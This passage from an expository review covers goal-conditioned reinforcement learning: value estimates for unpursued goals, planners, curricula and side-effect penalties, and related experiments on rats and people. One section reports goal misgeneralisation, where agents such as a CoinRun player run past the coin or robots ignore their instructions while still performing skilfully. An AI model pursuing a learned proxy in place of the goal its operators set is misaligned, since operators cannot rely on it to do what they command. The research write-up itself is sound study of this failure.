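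Joining fragments of different recordings gives accurate values only if the fragments meet. Suppose a network treats two positions on opposite sides of a thin wall as nearly the same state. It may then join a recording that ends on one side to one that starts on the other, and give a high value to a route that doesn't exist. Some offline methods learn conservative value estimates to reduce overestimation when they join recordings.

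A route can also exist but succeed only by luck. In *Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Bae, Hwang and colleagues (2026) call it a "path mirage" when an agent relies too heavily on a route because a few recordings happened to succeed. Their clearest example is a maze with two teleporters that each send the agent to one of three exits at random. One exit leads to a dead end, from which the agent can't reach the goal.

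A common way of learning values offline makes this error more likely. It gives more weight to outcomes better than the current estimate than to worse ones, so that poor actions in the recordings don't lower the estimate too much. But it can't distinguish a good action from a lucky result. Suppose a teleporter leads to an outcome worth 1 a third of the time and 0 otherwise. If the method gives better outcomes a weight of 0.9 and worse ones a weight of 0.1, the estimate settles at about 0.82, although the correct value is 0.33.

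Bae and colleagues designed a planner that looks for places where the recordings branch unpredictably. Before routing the agent through one of these places, it checks everywhere the agent might end up. If one of the branches leads to a dead end for the current goal, the planner heavily penalizes that step or removes it.

On three sets of recordings from the teleporter maze, with a simulated four-legged robot, the planner reached the goal in 90% to 93% of attempts, compared with 39% to 53% for the best earlier method on each set. Replacing the planner's step costs with costs based only on the learned values between neighbouring places reduced average success on two of the sets from 91% to 44%. When these older costs led the robot through a teleporter with a dead-end exit, it succeeded only about a third of the time.

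The improvement comes from caution as well as accuracy. The planner averages cost over the possible branches and assigns infinite cost to any dead end, so even a very small chance of reaching one would rule out a step. These costs can guide the agent safely through a maze like this one even if they are not good estimates of its return.

### What pursuing a goal corrects

When an agent pursues a goal, it tends to choose the actions it overestimates for that goal, and the results show whether the estimates were right. The estimate for the lever is 1 if the operator has never commanded g, but falls to 0.25 after 100 tries with g commanded. An agent sent to cell 6 keeps bumping into the wall, and each bump lowers the estimate. An estimate for an unpursued goal isn't tested this way, so it can stay wrong while the agent performs well on the goals it does pursue.

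Underestimates are less likely to be detected, even for the commanded goal. An agent that wrongly estimates an action to be useless will rarely take it, so it collects little evidence that the estimate is wrong.

Exposing an error doesn't guarantee that training will correct it. In the example with the lever and the seven-move route, an agent trained with HER could pull the lever for each bin in turn, miss nine times out of ten, and still estimate 0.55, because relabelling would keep adding successes from pulls aimed at other bins. An offline agent can't learn from its failures unless someone adds them to the recordings.

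An agent can correct its estimate for a goal without pursuing that goal. All-goals updates can use failures from any episode, and Zhao and colleagues corrected estimates for goals that no agent could reach. The accuracy of an estimate for an unpursued goal therefore depends on whether the training data include failures at that goal and whether the learning method counts them in the right proportion.

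## How the commanded goal steers action, and how other values still affect it

An agent with accurate estimates for both ends of the corridor still walks toward only one at a time. The action rule, which turns estimates into behaviour, determines which one. In its simplest form, the rule takes the action with the highest Q(s, a, g), where g is the commanded goal. We say an agent pursues a goal when it uses that goal as g to choose its actions.

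### Switching the goal

At cell 3, the estimates for the two ends mirror each other:

| Move from cell 3 | Value for A (cell 1) | Value for B (cell 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Left | 0.9 | 0.729 |
| Right | 0.729 | 0.9 |

With A as the input, moving left has the higher value, so the agent goes left. If the operator changes the input to B, the agent goes right. The switch doesn't change the weights, so the agent has learned nothing new about the corridor.

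Suppose instead that the operator keeps A as the commanded goal and a programmer changes the estimates for B. If the estimates are in a table, the programmer can set both of B's entries to 100 and the agent will still go left, because the rule uses only A's column. Changing A's column affects the action only if it changes which move has the higher value. Raising A's value for moving right from 0.729 to 0.85 makes no difference, but raising it to 0.95 makes the agent go right.

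In LEO, the all-goals network that Matthews and colleagues built, the command matters only late in the computation, when the agent looks up its goal's row. Everything before that is the same whatever the command. A UVFA receives the goal from the start, so when given goal A, it computes no estimate for goal B unless someone runs it again with B as the input.

Psychologists use the word "goal" more narrowly. *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Colas, Karch and colleagues, 2020), a survey of agents that set their own goals, adopts a definition from psychology in which a goal represents something "the organism is committed to approach or avoid". By that definition, while the agent is pursuing A, B is only a goal it could have.

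### Critics at training time and at action time

Many agents choose actions without comparing values. In an actor–critic system, for example, the actor and the critic both receive the commanded goal, but the actor chooses the actions. After training, the critic's estimates can affect the agent's behaviour only if the critic is still running.

In 2017, Andrychowicz and colleagues tested a physical robot arm without its critic. The critic had learned in simulation from exact positions and from the speeds of the gripper and the box, and the actor never received those speeds. The physical robot had to estimate the box's position from camera images, but errors in those estimates did not affect the critic because the robot did not use it.

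Once training was over, the critic's estimates of return therefore had no effect on that robot's movements, whether for its commanded target or for any other, though they had shaped the actor during training.

Lin, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Policy Extraction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, reversed this arrangement. Their actor learns only to copy the actions in a fixed set of recordings, and the critic has no influence on its training. To choose an action, the actor proposes several, the critic scores each one for the commanded goal, and the agent takes the highest-scoring one. Only the order of the scores matters, as with Horde's control demons.

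Lin and colleagues compared the two arrangements on 30 simulated tasks. With one widely used type of critic, average success was 48% when the critic trained the actor and 68% when it only ranked the actor's proposals. They argue that a critic trained on fixed recordings can overrate unfamiliar actions and steer the actor toward them, with no new experience to correct the mistake. In one comparison, 7% of a copying actor's actions fell outside its normal range, compared with 17% and 31% of the actions from two critic-trained actors.

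### A language-conditioned value function

Robots that take commands in ordinary language now use value functions too. *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot model from Physical Intelligence that folds laundry, assembles boxes and makes espresso. This vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written command and outputs movements. A second, smaller network, the value function, takes the same command and estimates how many steps remain until the robot completes the task.

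Physical Intelligence illustrates this network's purpose with an example. A robot may fail to fit an espresso machine's portafilter (the handle that holds the ground coffee) because it gripped the handle at the wrong angle much earlier. A drop in the estimated value can show where the mistake happened, which a "failure" label on the whole attempt doesn't.

The training method works as follows:

1. The robot attempts a task, and a person labels each attempt as a success or a failure. An expert may also take over to correct mistakes.
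2. The value function learns from all the recorded attempts. Each step costs 1, and a failed attempt ends with a large penalty.
3. For each recorded action, the program compares the values before and after it to estimate the action's advantage, which is how much better it did than expected.
4. The program adds the words "Advantage: positive" to the input if the advantage is above a threshold for that task, and "Advantage: negative" otherwise. It always marks human corrections as positive.
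5. The robot model learns to reproduce all the recorded actions, good and bad, with these labels as part of its input.

Suppose the value function estimates that 300 steps remain, and 50 steps later it estimates that 230 remain. The robot has used 50 steps to get 70 steps closer, so the advantage is 20. If the robot instead crumples the shirt during those 50 steps and the estimate rises to 320, the advantage is −70.

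When the robot is working, the system always gives it the positive label. The conference version of *π∗0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2026) points out that the robot model does not query the value function at this stage. The value function still improved the robot's behaviour. Training on the robot's own experience more than doubled the number of successful espressos and folded items of varied laundry per hour, and roughly halved the failures. The robot also made espresso for 13 hours without stopping.

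Unlike a UVFA, this value function also estimates the return achieved by the mixture of people and earlier robot policies that produced its training recordings, rather than the return from the best possible pursuit of the goal. This is because it learns from the returns of complete recorded attempts. It could be given an image of the espresso machine with the command "fold the shirt", but its training pairs each attempt with that attempt's own command, so the estimate for a mismatched pair would depend on generalisation.

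### Who sets the goal

In the corridor, an operator types in the goal, and the espresso robot's user states it in a request such as "make me an espresso". During training, a program usually draws the goals at random, as in hindsight experience replay. Colas and colleagues survey agents they call autotelic, which invent or select their own goals and reward themselves for reaching them.

A system can also have goals at more than one level. When a user asks for an espresso, the π∗0.6 model first writes its own immediate sub-task, such as "pick up the coffee cup", and then generates movements with that text as part of its input. It updates the sub-task less often than the movements, which run at 50 commands per second.

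None of this changes the action rule, but it means that the process that chooses the commanded goal may itself use values. If that process uses the estimates for several goals to choose one, then goals the agent is not pursuing can affect its next action. These goals can also affect its actions in other ways, some of which work while the commanded goal stays the same.

### Features that goals share

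The programmer could change B's entries without affecting A because the estimates were in a table. In a neural network, the same weights help compute the estimates for both goals, so training on one goal can change the estimates for the other.

Suppose a network with one adjustable weight, w, estimates the value of moving right from cell 3 as w for goal A (reaching cell 1) and 1.2w for goal B (reaching cell 5). Its estimate for moving left under goal A is fixed at 0.9. When w is 0.75, the estimate for B is correct at 0.9, and an agent pursuing A moves left. An engineer then raises the reward at cell 5 from 1 to 1.5 and trains the network only on B. The correct value for B is now 1.35, so training raises w to 1.125. The estimate for moving right under goal A also rises to 1.125, which is above 0.9, so an agent commanded to reach cell 1 moves toward cell 5.

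The agent is still choosing the action with the highest estimate for A, but that estimate is now too high, so it looks as if the agent is pursuing the larger reward at cell 5. More training on A would lower that estimate again, and a network with more weights could fit both goals.

Sharing layers can also help the actor. *Reinforcement Learning with Unsupervised Auxiliary Tasks* (Jaderberg, Mnih and colleagues, 2016) describes UNREAL, an agent that played video games and explored three-dimensional mazes. Its task was to collect the game's reward, but additional outputs of its network learned auxiliary tasks whose only purpose was to improve the layers they shared with the actor. For one group of these tasks, the researchers divided the screen into a grid, and the network estimated how much the agent could change the picture in each square if it tried to.

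UNREAL never acted on these estimates, but learning them changed the shared layers that the actor used to choose its moves. In the mazes, it learned about ten times as fast as the previous best agent and averaged 87% of human experts' scores. Other additions, including predicting the next reward, also contributed, so these results don't measure the effect of the screen-changing goals alone.

Colas and colleagues leave auxiliary-task methods out of their survey because, in their view, goals do not affect the behaviour of such agents. This is true of UNREAL in the sense that the agent never tries to change a square of the screen, nor does it consult the values of those screen-changing goals when it acts. But training on those goals affects what the agent learns, so it behaves differently than it would have without them.

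It is hard to predict which way learning about unpursued goals will shift an agent's behaviour. Matthews and colleagues found that using one set of features for all 512 goals hurt performance on some easy ones. A change in behaviour after learning about an unpursued goal is not alone evidence that the behaviour has moved toward that goal.

### Choosing what to practise next

Some systems let auxiliary tasks control the agent. In *Learning by Playing* (Riedmiller, Hafner and colleagues, 2018), a scheduler switched a robot during training between its main task and simpler ones, such as moving an object. A simpler task is the commanded goal while the robot carries it out.

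*CURIOUS* (Colas, Fournier and colleagues, 2019) lets an agent choose which kind of goal to practise by its learning progress, the size of the recent change in its success rate. Suppose its success rate has risen from 20% to 50% at pushing, fallen from 80% to 70% at reaching, and stayed at 95% for gripping and 0% for an impossible task. Apart from some random choices, the agent practises pushing three times as often as reaching, because its success rate changed three times as much, and ignores the other two. A fall counts as much as a rise, so the agent returns to skills it is losing.

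CURIOUS measures success directly, whereas *Automatic Curriculum Learning through Value Disagreement* (Zhang, Abbeel and Pinto, 2020) uses value estimates for goals the agent is not yet pursuing. The method trains several critics on the same experience and, before each episode, compares their estimates for a set of candidate goals. The more the estimates for a goal differ, the more likely that goal is to become the next command.

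With three critics, the estimates might be:

| Candidate goal | Estimates from the three critics | Spread (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0 |
| Out of reach | 0, 0, 0 | 0 |
| Partly learned | 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 | 0.24 |

The program would choose the partly learned goal. The critics tend to agree about goals that the agent has mastered and goals that it has never come close to reaching, so their disagreement indicates which goals it has partly learned. Zhang and colleagues reported that their method performed better than earlier ones on 13 simulated robot tasks and 5 navigation tasks.

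Here the estimates for unpursued goals affect behaviour, since they determine where the agent goes in the next episode. The program selects goals by the spread of their estimates, which indicates what the agent has yet to learn, so a high value does not make a goal more likely to be chosen. The easy goal has the highest estimates, yet the program does not choose it. Adding 0.1 to all three estimates for the partly learned goal would leave its spread at 0.24 and its chance of selection unchanged. Once the program has chosen a goal, the agent seeks it under the ordinary action rule.

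Disagreement between critics can be low even when their estimates are wrong. In the earlier example of the lever and the ten bins, several critics trained with hindsight relabelling could all converge on the same wrong estimate. The method would then treat that estimate as reliable and rarely choose the goal.

### Planning through subgoals

A planner can find a route by treating values as distances, like those in Kaelbling's table. If each step gives a reward of −1 and there is no discount, a value of −12 means the goal is 12 steps away.

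Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2019), in *Search on the Replay Buffer*, built such a planner out of an agent's own memories:

1. The program takes a sample of states that the agent has visited and treats each one as a point on a map.
2. It asks the value function for the distance between every pair of points, and discards links that are too long for the estimates to be reliable.
3. It finds the shortest route over the remaining links from the agent's current state to the final goal.
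4. It gives the agent the first point on that route as its commanded goal, and repeats the process as the agent moves.

In tests on navigation tasks, including finding the way around simulated houses from images, the method could reach goals more than a hundred steps away and generalised much better than agents that tried to reach the final goal directly. The gain comes from using the value function only over short distances, where it is most accurate.

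A calculation in *Adaptive Coarse-to-Fine Subgoal Refinement for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Ke, He and colleagues, 2026) shows why an agent makes more wrong choices when its goal is far away. Suppose the agent is choosing between a point 5 steps closer to its goal and a point 5 steps further away. It picks the one with the shorter estimated distance to the goal, and the typical error in each estimate is 20% of the true distance. By the paper's formula, the agent chooses wrongly less than 0.1% of the time when the goal is 10 steps away, 36% of the time at 100 steps, and 49% of the time at 1,000 steps, which is close to chance.

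Their own planner therefore begins with large steps. It looks for a subgoal that makes the longer of the two remaining stretches as short as possible:

cost of subgoal w = max{ distance(s, w), distance(w, g) }

For a journey from cell 1 to cell 5, cell 2 has a cost of 3, because 3 steps would remain after it. Cell 4 also has a cost of 3 and cell 3 has a cost of 2, so cell 3 is the best subgoal. If the value function estimates that cell 3 is too far to reach reliably, the planner looks for another subgoal between the agent and cell 3, and repeats this until the next subgoal is close enough. During training, a network learns to propose subgoals with low costs, so the agent does not have to search through stored states when it acts.

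Across 11 sets of simulated tasks, this planner succeeded 37.5% of the time on average, compared with 23.2% for HIQL, an earlier method that uses two fixed levels of goals. The largest gains were in mazes. In one very large maze, where the agent had to join up short recordings, success rose from 0% to 57%. On cube-moving tasks, a method without subgoals did much better than the planner, succeeding 68% of the time with a single cube, compared with the planner's 23%. Ke and colleagues suggest that such tasks depend on precise contact and do not break down easily into places to pass through.

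When the planner's subgoals were replaced with states chosen at random from the recordings, success fell to 0% on all three tasks tested, compared with 82%, 42% and 16% for the full method. So the estimates for goals other than the final one affect where the agent goes, and conditioning the agent on an arbitrary intermediate state doesn't help.

Errors in these estimates can also send the agent to a bad subgoal. HIQL favours subgoals from which the value of the final goal is higher than it is from the current state. Bao, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *NFTR*, show that this approach overrates states on lucky routes, like those in the teleporter maze. Their method also estimates the detour through each subgoal, which is the distance to the subgoal plus the distance from there to the goal, minus the direct distance. If these distances are 3, 4 and 5, the detour is 2, and the subgoal gets less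 weight in training.

Planning can also fail when the values are right. If half of the successful recordings pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, a planner that learns one average subgoal may place it inside the obstacle. Bao and colleagues replaced this planner with one that can represent both routes, and this change accounted for most of their method's improvement.

The agent pursues the subgoal it receives, which for a few steps is the commanded goal of the part that chooses the movements. But the planner selects this subgoal only as a means to the final goal, and replaces it if the operator changes the final goal. The agent never pursues the candidates that the planner rejects. The planner uses their estimates to choose the best route, much as a driver may look up the times for three roads and take one.

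### Borrowing a policy learned for another goal

An agent can also use what it has learned about an old goal without ever taking it up again. Generalised policy improvement, which Barreto and colleagues combined with successor features, evaluates several old policies on a new goal and takes the best first step that any of them offers. In the notation introduced earlier, where Q(s, a, g | h) is the return on goal g if the agent takes action a and then pursues goal h, the rule is:

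take the action a with the highest value of maxₕ Q(s, a, g | h)

Suppose an agent in the corridor has learned to reach cell 1 (goal A) and cell 5 (goal B), and an operator now commands it to reach cell 4. The agent has no policy for cell 4. If it starts in cell 2, its old policies would give these returns on the new goal:

| First move from cell 2 | Then follow the policy for A | Then follow the policy for B |
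|---|---|---|
| Left | 0 | 0.729 |
| Right | 0 | 0.9 |

The highest entry is 0.9, so the agent moves right. It does so because the policy for B passes through cell 4 on its way to cell 5. The policy for A never gets there, whatever the first move.

Borsa and colleagues emphasise that the method relies on successor features to fill in such a table at once. If the values are exact, the combined behaviour is at least as good on the new goal as any old policy alone, and it can be better because the agent may follow different policies in different states. But if none of the old policies leads anywhere near the new goal, every entry in the table is 0 and the rule can't be used to choose between actions.

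The agent uses B's policy but does not pursue B. The ordinary estimate for B from cell 2, 0.81, does not appear in the table. Removing the reward at cell 5 would not change the agent's choice as long as it kept the policy. The agent also stops at cell 4, where an agent pursuing B would continue, although the first move alone would not distinguish the two agents.

### Penalising changes in other values

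In attainable utility preservation, the values of unpursued goals enter the reward itself. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, wanted agents to complete a task without causing needless side effects, such as breaking things that nobody had thought to mention in the reward. They gave the agent auxiliary goals and penalised any action that changed how well it could achieve them. With a single auxiliary goal B, a simplified version of the new reward is:

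r′ = r − λ | Q(s, a, B) − Q(s, do nothing, B) |

The number λ sets how heavily the penalty counts.

Suppose cell 3 of the corridor has a trapdoor that drops the agent into cell 1 but locks it in there for good. The commanded goal is A, and the auxiliary goal B is to reach cell 5. The agent can reach A in one move through the trapdoor, for a return of 1, or in two moves by walking, for a return of 0.9, so an ordinary agent would use the trapdoor.

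If the agent did nothing for one step, its value for B would be 0.81. The trapdoor reduces that value to 0, so with λ at 0.5 the penalty is 0.405 and the return falls to about 0.6. Walking left barely changes B's value at each step, since the agent could always turn back. After two small penalties, the return for walking is about 0.83, so the agent walks.

Turner and colleagues tested the method on small grids. In one, the shortest path to the goal required the agent to push a box irretrievably into a corner. An ordinary agent did this, while an agent with the penalty took a longer path that left the box movable. The auxiliary goals were random reward functions unrelated to boxes. In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) later found that a single random auxiliary reward was enough to prevent many side effects in a larger and more complicated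 game.

The formula penalizes the size of the change in B's value, whether the value rises or falls, so the agent is penalized even for making B easier to reach. For example, moving right from cell 3 raises B's value from 0.81 to 0.9. An agent trying to reach cell 5 would count that as progress, but this agent is not trying to reach it and is penalized for the move.

The estimate for B also does more than inform a choice of route, because the penalty gives the agent a second aim, which is to keep its ability to reach cell 5 roughly what it would have been if it had done nothing. If an experimenter altered the estimates for B, the agent might take the trapdoor even though its command and the reward for A had not changed. The estimate for a goal the agent does not pursue can therefore steer it toward an outcome other than that goal.

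### When the agent ignores its goal

Feeding a goal into the network does not guarantee that the agent will pursue it. Suppose a lamp in the corridor is always red when the operator commands A and green when the operator commands B. A network that sees both the lamp and the command can perform perfectly in training by responding to the lamp alone. If the operator later commands B while the lamp is red, an agent that learned to do this will walk to cell 1, as it did for A.

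Researchers call this kind of failure goal misgeneralisation. The agent remains capable in a new situation but pursues something other than the goal it was supposed to learn. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2022) demonstrated it with CoinRun, a game in which an agent jumps over obstacles to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it elsewhere, the agent often ran past it and continued skilfully to the end.

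CoinRun has no separate goal input, so the coin's position on the screen was the agent's only cue for where to go. The agent had learned to ignore this cue because running to the right had always earned the same reward. Placing the coin at random in a small share of the training levels made the failure much less common.

Robots that take written commands can fail in the same way. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested vision-language-action models on variations of a standard set of simulated tasks. Changing the camera angle or the robot's starting position greatly reduced the success rate, while rewording the instruction made little difference. Further tests showed that the models tended to ignore the instructions completely, so the small effect of rewording was not evidence that they understood different wordings. A model that ignores its instructions can still score well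 if the objects on the table are enough to identify the task.

To find out whether an agent responds to its command, an experimenter has to change the command and keep everything else the same, including any cue that accompanied it in training. In the corridor, the experimenter would leave the lamp red and switch the input from A to B. If the network has learned to rely on the lamp, its estimates for moving left and right will remain at 0.9 and 0.729. These are accurate estimates of the return on A, the goal the agent is still pursuing, but an observer who trusted the label would take them for poor estimates of the return on B.

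## Evidence from animals and people

An experimenter can give a rat a new goal by putting food in a maze the rat already knows, or by changing the rat's body so that it needs salt. With people, the experimenter only has to set a new task. If the rat or the person then does well straight away, they must have learned something useful for the new goal before they had it.

An animal could learn in two ways about an outcome it isn't seeking. It might store a value for that outcome, as a goal-conditioned value function does. Or it might learn how the world works, such as which turn leads where or which sound comes before which taste, and calculate values from that knowledge when it has to choose, which is planning from a world model. Both can produce good behaviour on the first attempt, so we can't tell from success alone which one the animal used.

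### Food on the eleventh day

In 1930, the psychologists Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik ran three groups of rats through a maze, giving each rat one trial a day. The experiment lasted 22 days and all the rats were hungry, according to Tufts University's teaching handout *Discovery of the Learning/Performance distinction*. One group found food at the end of the maze every day, and another never did. The third group found no food for the first ten days, then found it every day from day 11.

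Macmillan's textbook summary *Latent Learning* reports that the rats that always found food made steadily fewer errors, while those that never did kept wandering and made many. The rats that first found food on day 11 made far fewer errors on day 12. Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze* reports that they performed as well that day as the rats that had always found food. Psychologists call this latent learning because the learning doesn't show in behaviour until the animal has a reason to use it.

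The simplest kind of temporal-difference learning can't explain such a fast change, because value would spread back only one turn per meal and take about ten meals to cross a ten-turn maze.

Tolman proposed that the rats had formed a cognitive map of the maze and used it once there was food to find. A table of distances like Kaelbling's would also explain their behavior. If the end of the maze was one of the table's goals, ten days of wandering would have filled in the distance to it from every junction. On day 12, the rat would only have to take the end of the maze as its goal.

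Another possible explanation is that each rat replayed its memories of the maze during the day or so between its first meal and its next run, which would have spread the food's value back to the start. Dyna, an algorithm from 1990, learns from replayed experience in this way. The end of the maze may also have been slightly rewarding without food, for example if the trial ended there, though evidently not enough to stop the unfed rats from wandering.

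All of these explanations fit the error counts. Although latent learning is good evidence that rats learn routes they have no reason to take, it is poor evidence about whether rats store values for those routes.

### A lever that predicts salt

In *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, Robinson and Berridge (2013) tested rats before the rats had a chance to learn that an outcome had become good. They trained 12 rats with three levers that slid out of the wall, each with its own sound. After the first lever appeared, a tube delivered a salt solution about three times as strong as seawater into the rat's mouth. A sugar solution followed the second lever, and nothing followed the third. The rats didn't have to do anything to receive the solutions.

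After at least 50 pairings, the rats approached and nibbled the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever, sometimes pressing themselves against the opposite wall.

One night, the researchers gave the rats injections that mimic a severe shortage of sodium, which the rats had never experienced. The next day they presented the levers without any solutions. When the salt lever first appeared, the rats went to it within seconds, then sniffed, grasped and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their interest in the sugar lever did not change significantly, and they ignored the third lever, so the injections had not simply made them more excitable.

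When the rats received the strong solution again later that day, they licked in the way rats do for pleasant tastes about 40 times as often as before. Once their sodium levels had recovered, they were much less attracted to the salt lever, even though they had not tasted the strong solution since the test day.

A stored reward value can't explain this, because every earlier pairing had been unpleasant and temporal-difference learning would have given the salt lever a negative value. Robinson and Berridge propose that the rats remembered the lever's association with a salty taste, and that when the lever reappeared, their brains calculated a new value from this memory and the body's current state.

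Successor features similarly separate the forecast of an outcome from the weight placed on it. The rat's forecast of salt would stay the same, and the shortage would change only the weight on salt, from negative to positive.

Robinson and Berridge describe the change with a formula from Zhang, Berridge and colleagues (2009), in *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience*. In simplified form, it is:

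Ṽ(s) = r + log κ + γV(s′)

Here r is the cue's learned value and κ reflects the current state of the brain's reward circuits. In the state the animal was trained in, κ is 1, so log κ is 0 and the learned value is unchanged. If r is −1, no later rewards are expected, and log κ rises to 2, the value becomes 1. A single κ for all cues would raise the value of the other two levers just as much, which did not happen. κ must therefore depend on what each cue predicts, and the memory of saltiness could supply that information.

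Touching the lever did not produce salt, however, so the rats were attracted to a signal rather than working to obtain salt. Robinson and Berridge acknowledge other experiments in which rats newly short of sodium did not perform actions that would obtain salt until they had tasted it in that state. They also cite one in which a shortage directly increased pressing on a lever associated with salt. Planning an action may therefore require experience that reacting to a cue does not.

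The brain mechanism is also unsettled. In separate rats, Robinson and Berridge found that seeing the salt lever while short of sodium strongly increased a marker of neural activity in the nucleus accumbens, a region that receives dopamine. But *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* (2019) found that blocking dopamine receptors there had no effect on salt appetite.

### Bodily need as an input

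The idea that a cue's attraction depends on the animal's current state is older than these experiments. *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* (2018) traces it to the psychologist Frederick Toates in the 1980s. The idea suggests a natural version of the goal-conditioned value function, with bodily need in place of the commanded goal.

*Neural Networks With Motivation* (2021) uses temporal-difference updates to train networks that estimate the future reward of each action from the current state and needs. The needs determine how much each reward is worth, and the agent takes the action with the highest estimate. In one task, one of these neural networks found routes through a transport network without relearning its weights.

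A rat with such a network could value a lever differently when hungry than when thirsty. The salt experiment is harder to explain because the rats had never been short of sodium, so experience could not have corrected their estimates for that need. The network would have to generalise from other needs, or evolution would have to supply what experience had not. Evolution is a reasonable candidate, since wild animals often run short of sodium.

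Other models put need into the reward by adding a drive function, which measures how far the body is from its ideal state, and rewarding whatever reduces that distance. *Computational Mechanisms of Osmoregulation* (2022) used this approach to reproduce animals' tendency to approach salt at some concentrations and avoid it at others. *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory Accounts for Sodium Appetitive State- and Taste-Dependent Dopamine Responding* (2023) used it to model how sodium need and taste together affect dopamine. These models show that reinforcement learning can produce need-dependent behaviour, but a good fit is not evidence that an animal stores a separate value for each need.

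### Old solutions at new prices

Researchers can change a person's goal by changing what each outcome is worth. In *Multi-task reinforcement learning in humans*, Tomov, Schulz and Gershman (2021) asked people to make two choices in a row that led to a final state with different amounts of several resources. The value of each resource changed between trials, and participants saw the new values before choosing. After training on several sets of values, they faced a set they had never seen.

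The researchers compared people's choices with four strategies. Two were a UVFA and the combination of successor features with generalised policy improvement, which reuses the best of the old policies. The others were a planner, which recalculates the worth of every known route, and a model-free learner, which relies on past rewards and cannot adjust them to the new values.

Tomov and colleagues report that three exploratory experiments and a large preregistered one all favoured policy reuse. In the published paper, they limit this conclusion to participants who could learn the task.

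A later brain-imaging experiment makes the difference between the strategies easier to see. Hall-McMaster, Tomov and colleagues (2025), in *Neural evidence that humans reuse strategies to solve new tasks*, had 38 people collect gems from one of four cities. Each city held fixed numbers of three kinds of gem, and prices changed between trials. These are the profits for two of the four training tasks and one new task:

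| City | Gems of each kind | Training prices 1, −1, 0 | Training prices −1, 1, 0 | New prices 1, 1, −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120, 50, 110 | 70 | −70 | 60 |
| B | 90, 80, 190 | 10 | −10 | −20 |
| C | 140, 150, 40 | −10 | 10 | 250 |
| D | 60, 200, 20 | −140 | 140 | 240 |

The best city in every training task was either A or D. At the new prices, a planner that compares all four cities chooses C. Policy reuse compares only A and D, so it chooses D.

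On 69% of test trials, people chose one of the two solutions they had previously favoured. They picked the better of the two on 93% of those trials, so they were not just repeating a habit. Brain scans also detected the old solutions in visual and prefrontal areas during new tasks. The stronger this signal was in people's visual areas, the more often they reused the old solutions.

This is good evidence against a planner with complete knowledge, but people may have planned from incomplete knowledge. They chose B and C each on only about 6% of training trials, or around three times per block, so they may not have remembered what was there. They also had little to gain by switching, since the best city never beat the better of their old favourites by more than 20 points.

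The averages are weaker evidence about UVFAs. In three of the four test tasks, the new prices are closest to training prices that favoured the city policy reuse would choose, so a network that generalised by similarity would choose it too. The prices in the table are the exception, because they are equally close to a set that favoured A and a set that favoured D. Hall-McMaster and colleagues also identify this as a task on which the two accounts predict different choices. The overall rate of reuse combines all four tasks, so it can't distinguish between the accounts.

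If people reuse policies in this way, they store a forecast of what each old choice yields and work out that choice's value for the new goal when they see the prices. This takes less calculation than full planning, but it doesn't require a stored value for a goal they have never pursued.

People seem to plan more in other tasks. Ludwig, Siegel and Schulz (2025, *Multi-task Learning in the Human Brain*) had 42 people collect fruit from a market for animals with different tastes. The fruit stayed in place for nine trials. Participants fed one, two or three different animals in the first six trials and three new ones in the rest. When the animals were new, a planner that stored the fruit's locations fitted 24 people best. An equal mixture of this planner and a learner that stored rewards separately for each animal fitted the other 18 best.

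Ludwig and colleagues did not test UVFAs or successor features, so their result doesn't directly contradict that of Tomov and colleagues. The market also had only two left-or-right choices per trial, which made planning easy. Participants who had fed more kinds of animal in training did better with new animals, perhaps partly because they had explored more of the market.

### Solving tasks before they come up

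People might also do their planning early, and store the results. Carvalho, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2025), in *Preemptive Solving of Future Problems*, call this multitask preplay, and give the example of someone who passes a grocery store while looking for coffee:

1. The person walks to the coffee shop and notices the grocery store on the way.
2. Later, they mentally replay the walk and imagine turning off toward the grocery store.
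3. They learn from both the real and the imagined steps, updating Q(s, a, g) for coffee and for groceries.
4. When they need groceries, they follow the stored values with little further planning.

This produces a goal-conditioned value function with a trained estimate for a goal the person has not pursued. A world model generates the imagined steps, but most of the planning happens before the person chooses. Carvalho and colleagues credit Kaelbling with first describing this combination of simulated experience and learning about many goals.

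In each experiment testing the idea, 100 people learned to collect some objects in grid mazes and then had to collect others. In one experiment, a new opening created a 55-step route to the test object, while the best route along a familiar path took 61 steps. People reused part of a familiar path 63% of the time. Multitask preplay did so 99.5% of the time, compared with 39% for a planner that searches one path at a time to its end and 0% for one that always finds the shortest route.

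The human rate is between those of preplay and the first planner, slightly closer to the planner's. Some people may have planned while others relied on stored values. People may also prefer familiar paths because unknown ones seem risky, as Carvalho and colleagues note about a similar experiment.

An ordinary UVFA never reached the object, and one trained with hindsight relabelling succeeded only about 6% of the time. Both failed because their training had not covered the relevant part of the maze. This is evidence against learning only from real experience, but not against storing values by goal, which preplay also does.

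Response times provide more direct evidence, assuming people take longer to respond when they have to plan. In another experiment, participants started either partway along a familiar route, 56 steps from the object, or in an unfamiliar place 44 steps away. They made their first move slightly faster from the familiar place, even though the route was longer. The median difference was 0.06 in log response time, or about 6% if the logarithm is natural.

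In further experiments, people started at the point where they would have to leave a familiar route to reach a new object. Their first move was about 12% to 19% faster there than in an unfamiliar place the same distance from the object. They were still faster when nobody had told them during training which object they would later have to collect. A stored value would explain this, but people may also respond faster in a familiar place because they know where they are. Carvalho and colleagues call their evidence indirect and suggest eye tracking or brain imaging as a next step.

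They also tested people in a version of Craftax, the game that Matthews and colleagues used for their 512 goals. People had a full map during training but could see only their immediate surroundings during the test. Participants reused familiar paths about 67% of the time, whether or not they had known which stone they would need to find. Multitask preplay succeeded in 97.5% of tests, and the ordinary UVFA succeeded in none.

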